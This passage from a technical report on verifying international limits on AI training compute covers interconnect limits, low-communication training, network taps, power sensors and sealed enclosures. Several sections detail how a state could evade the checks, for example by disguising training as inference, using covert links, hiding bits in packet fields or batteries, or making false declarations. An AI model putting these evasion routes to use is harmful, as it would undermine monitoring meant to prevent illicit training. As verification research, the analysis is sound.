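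Even a perfectly isolated pod of 128 H800s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about two and a half years, if the model fitted in its memory. It could pass 10^24 arithmetic operations, the level above which one draft treaty would ban training, in about nine months. Pods can hold back the largest runs, but an agreement with a threshold that low would need smaller pods or another method.

### Limits enforced by switches and network cards

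Rewiring is a crude way to limit connections between chips, and the network equipment could limit them instead. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A "fixed set" lets each chip communicate at high speed only with named partners. An "adjustable cap" limits how many chips may connect, or how much bandwidth they share, and an authority can raise or lower it later. Both ideas began as features for new chips. For installed chips, the NIC or the switch would have to enforce the rule.

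Equipment with some of these functions already exists. *NET4EXA* (2026) describes plans for a supercomputer network that uses partition keys, labels that confine traffic to one group of machines. Operators use such partitions to keep customers or projects apart, and whoever administers the network can change them. Under an agreement, the verifier would need to hold the administrator's credentials, and the switch would need firmware that the owner could not replace.

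O'Gara and colleagues point out that no part of the network is an ideal place for the check. The owner can alter the management software, which can monitor the whole cluster. Switches and NICs are harder to alter, but each can detect only the devices connected directly to it. Someone would have to give them the list of permitted partners and keep it current. At the failure rate Rahman gives for Meta's Llama 3 training run, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have nearly 50 hardware failures a day, and the verifier might have to approve a replacement part for many of them.

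Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface card (NIC), because a device on the main data path can block traffic regardless of how the accelerator works. The same card could in principle work with both Nvidia and Huawei chips. They expect this approach to be costly for the largest cloud companies, which already have their own network hardware and ways of configuring clusters. A replacement card could come from a supplier that both governments accept.

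A NIC restricts only the traffic that passes through it. The 72 chips in an NVL72 rack would still communicate over NVLink at full speed, so the rack is the smallest pod this method can create. Data can also leave an accelerator through the host CPU and its separate network connection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to that route. The management controllers also have their own network, and even standard Ethernet cable usually carries at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times the proposed limit. The verifier would have to restrict all of these routes.

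### Encryption that admits only approved chips

Another way to control membership is to encrypt all traffic between accelerators and give the keys only to approved recipients. Petrie and Aarne set out a protocol for this as part of their design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A small trusted "guarantee processor" handles each accelerator's traffic, and a modified NIC could play that part. The cluster forms in seven steps:

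1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices it must send to.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission. The authority returns a certificate and the public keys of the approved recipients.
4. The guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its outgoing link.
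5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender also has approval.
7. They load the key into the hardware on their incoming links, and can then read the sender's data.

The third step limits the cluster. The authority can refuse the connection, or approve it for a limited time or bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which each processor looks up the public keys in a local table. This protects the owner's data from eavesdroppers but would let the owner build a cluster of any size.

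The arithmetic of encryption is cheap. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte for a common method, AES-GCM, on an H100 that can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second:

NVLink, 900 GB/s: (900 × 10^9 × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3 percent of the chip's computing power

PCIe, 128 GB/s: (128 × 10^9 × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.5 percent

(The printed formula for PCIe, the connection to the host, uses the wrong bandwidth, but the result is correct for 128 GB/s.) These figures leave out the delays that encryption adds. Confidential mode made training steps on Blackwell 11 to 24 percent longer, which suggests that 3 percent is optimistic for a real run.

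The H100 has dedicated encryption circuits for PCIe but not for NVLink. Its ordinary computing units could encrypt NVLink traffic, but Petrie and Aarne say this would first require a safe way to deliver the keys to those units. Network interface cards (NICs) are a better place to start, since modern ones can encrypt up to 800 Gb/s as data passes through.

The protocol uses one session key per sender, because accelerators often send the same data to many others. An owner who broke into one approved device could use the keys stored there to read or imitate every device that sends to it. Some switches also add up gradients in transit to save time, and they would have to join the cluster as trusted devices. Most importantly, encryption cannot keep any device out if the owner can replace the special NIC with an ordinary one. A sealed enclosure has to prevent the accelerator from communicating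 any other way.

### The A800 and H800

The United States has already tried restricting links, though less severely. In October 2022 it barred exports to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and interconnect bandwidth, with the bandwidth threshold set at 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both kept their full speed in the number formats that AI training uses.

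Chinese developers trained competitive models on A800s and H800s. Baichuan used 1,024 A800s for its Baichuan 2 models, the larger of which had 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, was among the best openly available models when it came out in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers adapted to the hardware by having chips calculate and communicate at the same time, sending each token to at most four servers, and reserving 20 of the H800's 132 computing units for communication. Those 20 units, about 15 percent of the total, are a rough measure of the computing capacity lost to the interconnect limit, although some of them would have handled communication on an H100 too.

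By then the US government had given up on the approach. In October 2023 it dropped the bandwidth threshold and began restricting exports of both chips based on their computing power.

Training V3 on H800s is good evidence that skilled engineers can work around a moderate cut in bandwidth, but much weaker evidence about pods. The H800 lost a little over half of its bandwidth inside the server, and could still use 400 Gb/s NICs to reach other servers. Scher and Thiergart would leave bandwidth within a pod unchanged and cut the bandwidth of links leaving it by a factor of 400,000. Nobody has tried to train a frontier model under such a restriction, or retrained V3 on H100s to measure how much the slower links hindered training.

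### Training with little communication

The more serious objection is that some training methods require less communication between chips. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the net change, which can be compressed. In the original experiments, a model with 150 million parameters lost little quality with 500 steps between exchanges. In a later test by others, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than under ordinary training when exchanges were 125 steps apart, and worse still when they were 500 steps apart.

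The technique has since worked on larger models. Rahman describes Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters that its developers trained over the internet. They compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss, and the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time calculating. The trillion-parameter example looks quite different with 150-fold compression:

| Link speed | Full gradients, 2 TB | Compressed update, 13 GB |
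|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 25 Gb/s | 11 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 18 minutes |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 30 hours |

If a step takes 6 seconds, about the same as for Llama 3.1, and the pods exchange updates every 500 steps, they have 50 minutes for each exchange. At 100 Mb/s, the exchange finishes in the background and adds almost no time. At 1 Mb/s, it takes 30 hours, which makes the run about 36 times slower than with fast links. Links slow the run once their speed falls below about 36 Mb/s.

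A 1 Mb/s limit therefore still works in this example, but it slows training by less than the 100-fold Scher and Thiergart aimed for. Clymer reads Google's results as showing that exchanges can be about 2,000 times less frequent with minimal loss. If that held for a model with a trillion parameters, the slowdown would shrink to about ninefold, and longer steps would shrink it further. Nobody has shown that such long intervals and such heavy compression work together on a model this large, and a pod of 128 H100s might not have enough memory to train one. Still, the trend favours the cheater, and the parties would have to lower the limit as methods improved, though it cannot go much lower before it interferes with text.

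Limits written for ordinary networks are far too loose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, counts chips in different places as one cluster if more than 25 Gb/s runs between their host machines. The compressed update crosses a 25 Gb/s link in 4 seconds. The draft also counts any chips "networked to perform workloads together", which closes this gap legally, but an inspector would have to prove what the chips were doing.

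Rahman's simulations give the fullest estimates of how much slow links hinder training. They model a developer who hides chips at many small sites, each with no more than 16 H100-equivalents, and trains for up to two years. The developer aims for 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds obligations.

| Link speed | Sites needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
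| 300 Mb/s | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 Mb/s, the hardware does about 37 percent of the useful work it would do in a single cluster, and the project costs about three times as much. A government could easily afford the difference. The cost rises 24-fold between 30 and 10 Mb/s, which suggests that a limit of 1 Mb/s could be very expensive to work around if the verifier could enforce it. However, pods of 128 chips would do better than Rahman's small sites. The simulations also stop at 10 Mb/s and extrapolate well beyond experience, since the largest real run of this type used about a twentieth of the target computation.

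Rahman rates country-wide caps on internet bandwidth, meant to catch hidden sites, as having low effectiveness against states and an extreme burden on everyone else. Under such caps, a chip owner could pass for an ordinary household. The rating does not apply to cables inside a declared data centre. For hidden sites, Rahman recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and a rule that sites with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory must register. The memory rule would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by roughly half, because a developer staying under the limit would have to train a smaller model or split a large one across sites.

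*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also expects low-communication training to make these limits less useful, and would use them only alongside controls on total computing. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they doubt that better methods will close the whole gap between gradients and text.

### Reinforcement learning

The calculation assumes that the owner is doing pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training favours the approaches that scored well. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is a form of inference that the limit is designed to allow.

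Clymer imagines a state that declares 95 percent of its chips and hides 5 percent. The declared chips generate attempts, and the hidden chips use the best attempts to update the model. Several studies suggest that training on a well-chosen 5 percent of attempts works nearly as well as training on all of them. The declared chips periodically need the updated model. At 100 KB/s, a 3 GB piece of it would arrive in about eight hours, and Clymer thinks a delay of a few hours would do little harm.

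If bandwidth were the only limit, the owner might not even need a secret site. A pod writes about 17 KB of text per second, by Scher and Thiergart's figures. If each pod forwarded only the best 5 percent of it, one pod could receive the output of nearly 150 others through a 1 Mb/s link and do the training itself. An inspector would see correctly wired pods exchanging permitted amounts of data.

Clymer concludes that bandwidth limits and the other checks prototyped so far would hardly slow training, and proposes three stronger measures. Any one of them would probably be enough against current methods:

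- The verifier confirms that the declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory.
- The verifier has the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, so that an undeclared model never finishes loading.
- The verifier recomputes samples of the output so precisely that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could be hiding something else. Existing prototypes leave about 1 percent.

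These measures go well beyond restricting cables. They need devices that record traffic and a trusted place to rerun the computation. When Clymer first wrote the essay, nobody had demonstrated any of them at the required level, though a note added later calls the memory check and the recomputation "probably workable". Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around the measures, unless AI systems were doing the research quickly. The assessment rests on about a week's work, but its main point, that reinforcement learning consists largely of permitted activity, does not depend on the exact numbers.

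Small-scale research would continue too. A state with 100,000 accelerators would have about 780 pods, and each could train a small model to test an idea. The results would be a few numbers, which pass easily through any link.

### What the limits do to inference

A well-chosen limit would barely affect text services, but it would hamper other uses. A 1 MB image takes 8 seconds to enter a pod at 1 Mb/s, so a pod of 128 chips could accept fewer than eight images a minute. Video would be impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest reserving most pods for text and supervising the rest more closely, or limiting only the data a pod sends out. The second option would allow a model to take images as input but not to produce them.

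Pod size matters as much as the outside link. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit in a server with eight H100s at its usual precision, so pods of four chips would prevent efficient use of large models as well as training. Negotiators might want that if they consider running certain models dangerous. If they do not, even pods of 128 chips may be too small for efficient use. DeepSeek's report on V3 recommends at least 320 GPUs working together for the stage that generates text. V3 can run on fewer, but each chip then serves fewer users, and the owner would blame the treaty for the loss.

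### Keeping the links slow

Inspectors can verify the layout of a data centre more easily than anything inside a chip, because they can trace cables by hand and monitor switches with cameras. These checks also do not rely on a secret key that the owner could steal.

They cannot stay beside every rack, however, and a state has its own technicians and cable. A single hidden fibre could restore 400 Gb/s to a pod, far more than the owner needs. In the trillion-parameter example, a covert link of 36 Mb/s, slower than many home internet connections, would cancel the limit completely. Scher and Thiergart note that a 5G phone can reach about 500 Mb/s and suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. The verifier would also have to seal the cabling and check every cable, power line and spare part that enters the cage.

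The owner may not have to tamper with many machines, either. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges that carry averaged gradients between clusters. One altered device per pod might be enough, or 16 devices for a run with 2,048 chips. Inspectors who checked a random tenth of the pods in a large data centre would have about an 81 percent chance of examining at least one of the 16, but they would still have to recognise that it had been altered.

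Enforcing a limit in switches or NICs again requires trusting their manufacturers. Huawei is one of the world's largest suppliers of network equipment, and American companies, including Nvidia, supply most of the networks in American AI data centres. A government could have a manufacturer in its own country sign firmware that reports a limit of 1 Mb/s but forwards data much faster. A separate limiter simple enough for both sides to take apart and inspect would be safer than a rule inside a complicated switch. Each side could also build its own limiter and connect the two in series, so that data passes no faster than the slower one allows. Neither side would then have to trust the other's limiter, but this arrangement would not detect a cable that bypasses both.

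If a state openly quits the agreement, it can return the switches to full speed or replace the cables. Scher and Thiergart see this ease of reversal as an advantage when governments are deciding whether to join, and as a weakness if the agreement has to last for decades. The parties could remove the fast switches and optical parts from each site so that a departing state would have to find thousands of replacements, though China and the United States could both get them from their own companies.

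## Network taps and power sensors

A verifier can also leave the accelerators and their network unchanged and measure them from outside. A network tap copies the traffic on a link without taking part in the computation, and a power sensor records how much electricity a chip, a rack or a building draws. Baker and colleagues treat taps and sensors as separate layers of verification, and think a full version of either could eventually verify compliance on its own.

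Network taps and power sensors can monitor chips already in service without relying on the chips' firmware, keys or maker. Even if Huawei had secretly copied an Ascend chip's keys, the chip would still have to receive data, send results and draw current, all of which these devices can measure. Both governments would have to trust the measuring devices instead, but these are far simpler than an accelerator, and engineers from both sides can agree on the design and take samples apart.

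### From copied traffic to a repeated computation

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026, describes how taps could check an owner's account of its work. With the replay stage that the note leaves to a separate facility, the protocol has six steps:

1. The owner declares what its machines are running, including the code, data and models.
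2. Taps copy the traffic on the monitored links, record the time, and compute a hash of each batch of data.
3. The taps send the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them.
5. The owner delivers that data, along with the model and settings that produced it, to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard.
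6. The trusted cluster repeats the declared computation and checks whether the result matches the hash.

The hash acts as a commitment. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so once the verifier holds the hash, the owner cannot substitute other data later. The verifier can also store any number of hashes without seeing the model's weights or the customers' questions. The weights and questions enter only the trusted cluster, which should output only the verdict.

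The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If the owner had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, the chance that 3,200 random checks would include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 96 percent

This calculation, from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, does not depend on how much traffic the site produces, so the trusted cluster can be small. Repeating a thousandth of the work of 100,000 accelerators would take about 100 of the same type. Detecting rarer lies takes more checks, about 32,000 for a rate of 0.01 percent.

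These checks confirm that the declared work took place, but like attestation, they don't rule out undeclared work. Ruling it out requires a good estimate of how much work the chips could have done, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

### Hashes from a chip that only one side trusts

The fingerprinting design avoids any processor that both the owner and the verifier must trust, because neither can be sure that a chip is free of hidden alterations. The verifier would suspect that a chip from the owner produced false hashes, and the owner would suspect that a chip from the verifier leaked data. Each side therefore supplies some of the parts and watches the other's.

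The design puts a gateway on every link between the data centre and the outside world. The verifier's chip computes the hashes and sends them out over an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which contains no electronics, diverts part of the light from that fibre to the owner, who therefore receives a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner also has the original data, so it can compute the same hashes and would notice if the verifier's chip sent anything else.

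The chip could still leak information by varying when it sends each hash. To prevent this, a device under the owner's control receives the hashes and sends them on at regular intervals. The verifier has its own splitter after that device to check that the owner has not changed the hashes.

The owner could also hide messages in the data centre's outgoing traffic. Packets contain fields that the sender can fill in freely, such as a connection's port number. Choosing between two port numbers conveys one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers. Neither side may pick these numbers alone, so they use a coin-flip protocol in which each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two numbers. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

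Storing the data is affordable. A site with 100,000 GPUs that only generated text would send out at most about 1,260 petabytes a year, even with the most wasteful packaging. Hard drives for that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the site's cost.

Nobody has built the gateway yet, but according to the paper, a small team should be able to make a demonstration version in a few months from parts already on sale. As a working precedent for the taps, Cankaya cites the German stock exchange, which uses dozens of them to record trading. Some participants in trading want to hide what they do and regulators require complete records, but trading firms do not control the exchange's building.

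### Taps at the edge and taps inside

Cankaya compares taps at the edge of a data centre with taps on its two main internal networks. The costs are for parts only and leave out guards, cameras and inspections.

| | Edge of the data centre | Storage network | Network among accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a tap can record | Prompts, answers, administrators' commands | Datasets read, models loaded, training progress saved | Gradients and other intermediate results |
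| Traffic for 256 GPUs | Under 1 Gb/s | About 3 Tb/s, with bursts smoothed out | About 205 Tb/s |
| Coverage | Everything | Everything, as hashes | Random samples |
| Share of the data centre's cost | Below 0.01% | 0.3 to 0.5% | 0.2 to 1.5% |

Edge taps are cheap because text takes so little bandwidth. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya estimates about 600 Gb/s of traffic, then allows for 100 times as much in case the estimate is too low. Even with that allowance, the parts cost only $885,000, for a data centre worth about $9.3 billion. The taps can record a secret job's instructions going in and its results coming out, since both must cross the edge. That would be enough in principle, but in practice some hidden messages will get through, and edge taps record nothing about a computation that stays inside.

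Internal taps could record that computation directly. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, trace which data pass between accelerators during training. Besides gradients, chips that share one copy of a model exchange activations, the intermediate results for the text they are processing. The size of a set of activations is:

batch size × sequence length × model width × bytes per value

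A verifier could calculate from the declared model how large the transfers should be and how often they should occur. For a model 16,384 values wide, at 2 bytes per value, the transfer for one sequence of 8,192 tokens would be about 268 MB. Transfers of the wrong size would justify a closer look before anyone repeated a computation.

This traffic can exceed 25 terabytes per second among 256 GPUs, which is too much to record in full. Tapping only some of the links would let the owner route secret work over the others. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. The recorder captures about 0.01 percent of the traffic, and the owner cannot predict which part. A captured gradient is practically unique to one batch of data and one state of the model, so the trusted cluster can check it by repeating a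 short stretch of the declared run. If a secret job produced 1 percent of the traffic, 300 random samples would have a 95 percent chance of including some of it.

The equipment for this costs about $25,000 for a group of 256 GPUs worth $12 million, but there are not enough optical switches. Cankaya's parts list includes about 390,000 of them, based on the note's projection of 100 million H100-equivalents by 2027, but manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023. Covering just the current stock, assumed in the note to be 15 million H100-equivalents, would take almost 60,000. Cankaya therefore proposes starting with edge taps, adding storage taps over some months or a year, and tapping the accelerator networks over several years.

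### Copper links and encrypted traffic

A passive splitter works only on optical fibre, and only if the link can lose some light and still work. Many short links use a cheaper type of fibre that leaves too little margin for this, and replacing the optical parts on existing machines would cost about 1 percent of the data centre's price.

Copper cable is much harder to tap. A device has to receive the electrical signal, reconstruct it and send it on, which adds delay. The manufacturer could instead build a copying function into its switch chips, but that requires new chips and brings back the dependence on the manufacturer that taps were meant to avoid. Cankaya expects either solution to take at least a year to reach production.

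The NVLink connections in an NVL72 rack are copper, so a passive tap would not record the traffic among its 72 accelerators. Nvidia plans a larger rack with 576 accelerators, which Cankaya thinks could train a model of today's frontier scale by itself. Google's groups of TPUs use fibre that is difficult to split. A group can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a frontier training run could finish without crossing a tap placed between groups. For such machines, the verifier would have to rely on the edge and storage taps.

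Encrypted traffic is a smaller problem in most data centres. The host computer usually holds the keys, so the owner can save them and give them to the trusted cluster after the session ends. But a TEE hides its keys even from the owner, so the recorded traffic may be impossible to decrypt later. Cankaya suggests leaving the tapped links unencrypted and relying on the taps and guards to keep customers' data safe. Most non-Nvidia accelerators do not encrypt these links anyway.

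### When the repeated computation gives a different answer

Changing one bit of the data changes the whole hash, so the trusted cluster must reproduce the original output exactly. AI software often fails to do this because computers round after each addition, and an accelerator may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The resulting tiny differences can change which word the model picks, and then the rest of the text.

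The verifier could tolerate small deviations, but a cheating owner could then hide messages in them. With the best published method of checking, an owner can still hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a site with 200,000 GPUs that generates text at full speed:

200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 Mb/s

At that rate, the owner could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which the owner controls every word the site produces, but the leak is by far the largest left in the fingerprinting design.

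Engineers can remove most of the variation in results. Many systems already produce identical results if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek published code that does this for a frontier model, reportedly with little loss of speed. The owner would have to log these settings for every job, and the trusted cluster would need the same type of accelerator or software that imitates it exactly. For internal traffic, Cankaya suggests the taps store the sampled data instead of a hash, so the trusted cluster can accept a close match.

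### What the supply current reveals

Power sensors need no access to data. In each step of training, an accelerator runs the model on a batch of data, works backwards to find the gradients, and updates the weights. Inference involves only running the model. During the update, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, so its current drops briefly.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier used the traces to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it was not trained on.

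They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixes small weight updates into a stream of inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, whether or not the classifier caught them.

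In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached similar accuracy, about 98 percent, using the chip's own sensor readings, but only 43 percent against their hardest disguise. A state could replace those readings with an old recording, whereas to do the same with a clamp on the cable, it would have to tamper with the clamp.

### Comparing the current with the declaration

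A classifier of this kind may fail against a disguise nobody anticipated. A verifier could instead record what the declared work looks like and treat everything else as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings.

The declared activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of these activities alone, and the model scored how unusual each five-second stretch of current was. Kimpson then used separate recordings of text generation and idling to set the threshold for a suspicious score. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches exceeded the threshold.

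The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches containing hidden training, across five methods of disguise. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary text generation. The monitor caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At that rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 100,000 accelerators would produce more than 11,000 false alarms every hour. The estimate is also uncertain, because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor raised no alarm during the half hour of text generation, but the true rate during such work could still be as high as six per hour. A verifier would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many machines, which a large training run would cause but random errors rarely would.

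The method also depends on uncontaminated reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the owner's machines. In one experiment, Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely, and its behaviour on declared work gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later run disguised training themselves to check that the monitor still detects it.

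Recordings from a single day were not enough either, because a reference made in one session flagged 29 percent of the text generation from other days as suspicious. Kimpson's test used one chip and a very small model of 168 million parameters. An owner with hundreds of models and constantly changing demand would have far more to declare, and the study did not test the method under those conditions.

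### Metering the whole building

Installing a sensor on every accelerator is a large job. Installing a few meters on the main power feeds would be much simpler, but the meters would still have to be on site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10-megawatt AI data centre looks the same from the grid as any other facility that uses 10 megawatts, and that an owner can generate its own power.

During a large training run, thousands of accelerators calculate together and then communicate together, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference for many customers has no shared rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that tracks this training rhythm as its speed changes. When the owner made no effort to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes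 of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter needs only two readings per second.

They then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step succeeded. At its strongest, this hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught at least 87 percent of the runs over a full day. The owner would also need 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

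These results come from simulated power readings. The study also left out a state's simplest countermeasure, which is to put a large battery between the accelerators and the meter. The battery would smooth the load, and operators already have a legitimate reason to do that because swings in power use can disturb the grid. The verifier would have to put its meters on the accelerators' side of any battery or restrict how the owner uses it. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the detector.

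### Adding up the computation

A power meter might also show how much computation took place. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier could compare the measured total with what the declared work should have used, and attribute any excess to secret work.

Power draw is hard to convert into an amount of computation because the energy per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a 25-fold range in measurements on Nvidia A100s, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the range comes from the number format, since 32-bit numbers need much more energy than 8-bit ones. Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because the chip was multiplying different values. An owner could declare work that might plausibly need a lot of energy, run a version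 that needs less, and use the difference for other work.

Suppose the declared work in the 16-bit format takes up 42 percent of a machine's capacity. The cheapest secret operation, in an 8-bit format, adds 0.51 picojoules. The hidden work that the energy reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's full 16-bit capacity, is:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The 0.26 covers uncertainty about how much power the machine uses for other purposes. The secret work must also fit into the remaining 58 percent of the time, but 8-bit operations run twice as fast, so this limit is also 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter cannot rule out secret work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the whole period at its declared format. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

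More information lowers the bound, and each row of this table keeps the conditions above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Secret work costs at least as much energy as the language-model layers in the tests | 0.071 |
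| The machine was warm and loaded throughout, not idle and cold | 0.059 |

The second row goes beyond current technology, because verifiers have no deployable way to confirm an accelerator's clock speed from outside. Without that confirmation, the bound stays at about 1, and repeating the work barely helps. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's signal, but they have not tested this.

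Even the lowest figure would allow a serious violation. For 10,000 accelerators over 90 days, 5.9 percent of capacity is about 1.3 million GPU-hours at peak speed. DeepSeek's V3 run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, but at well below peak speed. The measurements cover individual A100s, and the researchers have not extended the calculation to a whole building, where an owner could also choose which machines do the declared work.

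### Keeping the monitors from spying or causing damage

A government that lets a rival attach devices to its most valuable computers will worry about espionage. The main safeguard is the splitter on the verifier's outgoing fibre, which lets the owner check everything the taps send. Cankaya adds that the taps should deliver their hashes in a fixed order and at fixed times, so that a corrupted tap cannot send hidden signals by varying the order or timing.

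Even a genuine hash can reveal the data behind it if that data is short. A language model chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could identify a single hashed token by hashing all of them and finding the match. According to the fingerprinting paper, a single specialised chip could find the text behind a hash of up to about seven tokens within a month. The remedy is to cover more text with each hash, at least ten tokens or, better, 100 packets.

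Power sensors present a similar risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical emissions to reconstruct a neural network's design and weights, and even users' text. But their own classifier worked almost as well when they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 per second, and the building meter needs only two per second. An owner could therefore insist on using the slowest sensor that works and keeping the recordings inside the trusted cluster.

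Sabotage is mainly a concern at the edge, where the gateway receives all traffic and sends it on. A corrupted gateway could change a command or an answer, so the owner would put its own splitters before and after it and compare the two copies of the traffic. Internal taps are less dangerous because a passive splitter cannot insert anything into a training run. An ordinary gateway failure would also be expensive, since it would cut off a group of 256 GPUs that, by Cankaya's estimate, can earn around $100,000 a day. Each link would therefore need a spare.

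Both sides would also want to know that the installed devices match the approved design. Cankaya and the fingerprinting paper favour chips called FPGAs, whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory would not know in advance what the circuit would be. The parties could publish the designs, dismantle sample devices, and keep the rest under watch from the workshop to the rack so nobody could swap in an altered one. Germany has approved an FPGA-based network card for classified networks up to the NATO SECRET level, but it was checking equipment for its own use, which is easier than satisfying two rivals at once.

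### What a state could still hide

A trained model is a large file, and a state that controls the building would look for a way to get it out unobserved. Unintended radio signals are too slow for this. The fastest that Cankaya found in laboratory tests carried about 1,000 bits per second over three metres, so a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send. A hidden cable or a storage drive in an employee's bag would get it out in minutes or hours. Taps therefore give little assurance unless guards and cameras also control what enters and leaves the site.

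The state could also use the model where it is, but the answers would then have to cross the edge. A small research experiment produces only a few numbers, which are easier to conceal than the model's answers. An owner could send them out through almost any remaining gap, including the timing of faked hardware failures, which could carry about a thousand bits a day by the fingerprinting paper's estimate. If the experiment were small enough to run in one copper-linked rack, its traffic would not cross an internal tap, and its power draw could fall within a power meter's margin of error.

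False declarations are harder to deal with, because repeating a computation confirms what the chips did but doesn't show what the computation was for. An owner could describe practice attempts from reinforcement learning as answers to customers, and the trusted cluster would reproduce them perfectly. Somebody therefore also has to examine the declared code and data, but, as with attestation, no test yet works reliably against deliberate disguise. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade taps and sensors until research on these problems makes substantial progress.

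## Sealed enclosures around existing machines

Licensing firmware, signed work records, link limits and network taps all become less reliable if the owner can open the machines in private. A sealed enclosure either shows that it has been opened or triggers a penalty when it is. It can surround a single chip, a server tray, a rack or a whole building.

A tamper-evident enclosure relies on seals, cameras and inspectors. According to an article in American Scientist (2006), a seal is meant to show later that somebody got in, not to keep people out as a lock does. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors and a circuit that reacts at once by erasing secret keys or permanently disabling the accelerator.

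Tamper-evident enclosures are easier to build because they probably need no battery or self-destruct circuit. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that the results would be ready for use in one to three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to five years for enclosures that destroy the chip, and rates their feasibility as medium.

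### The record of seals

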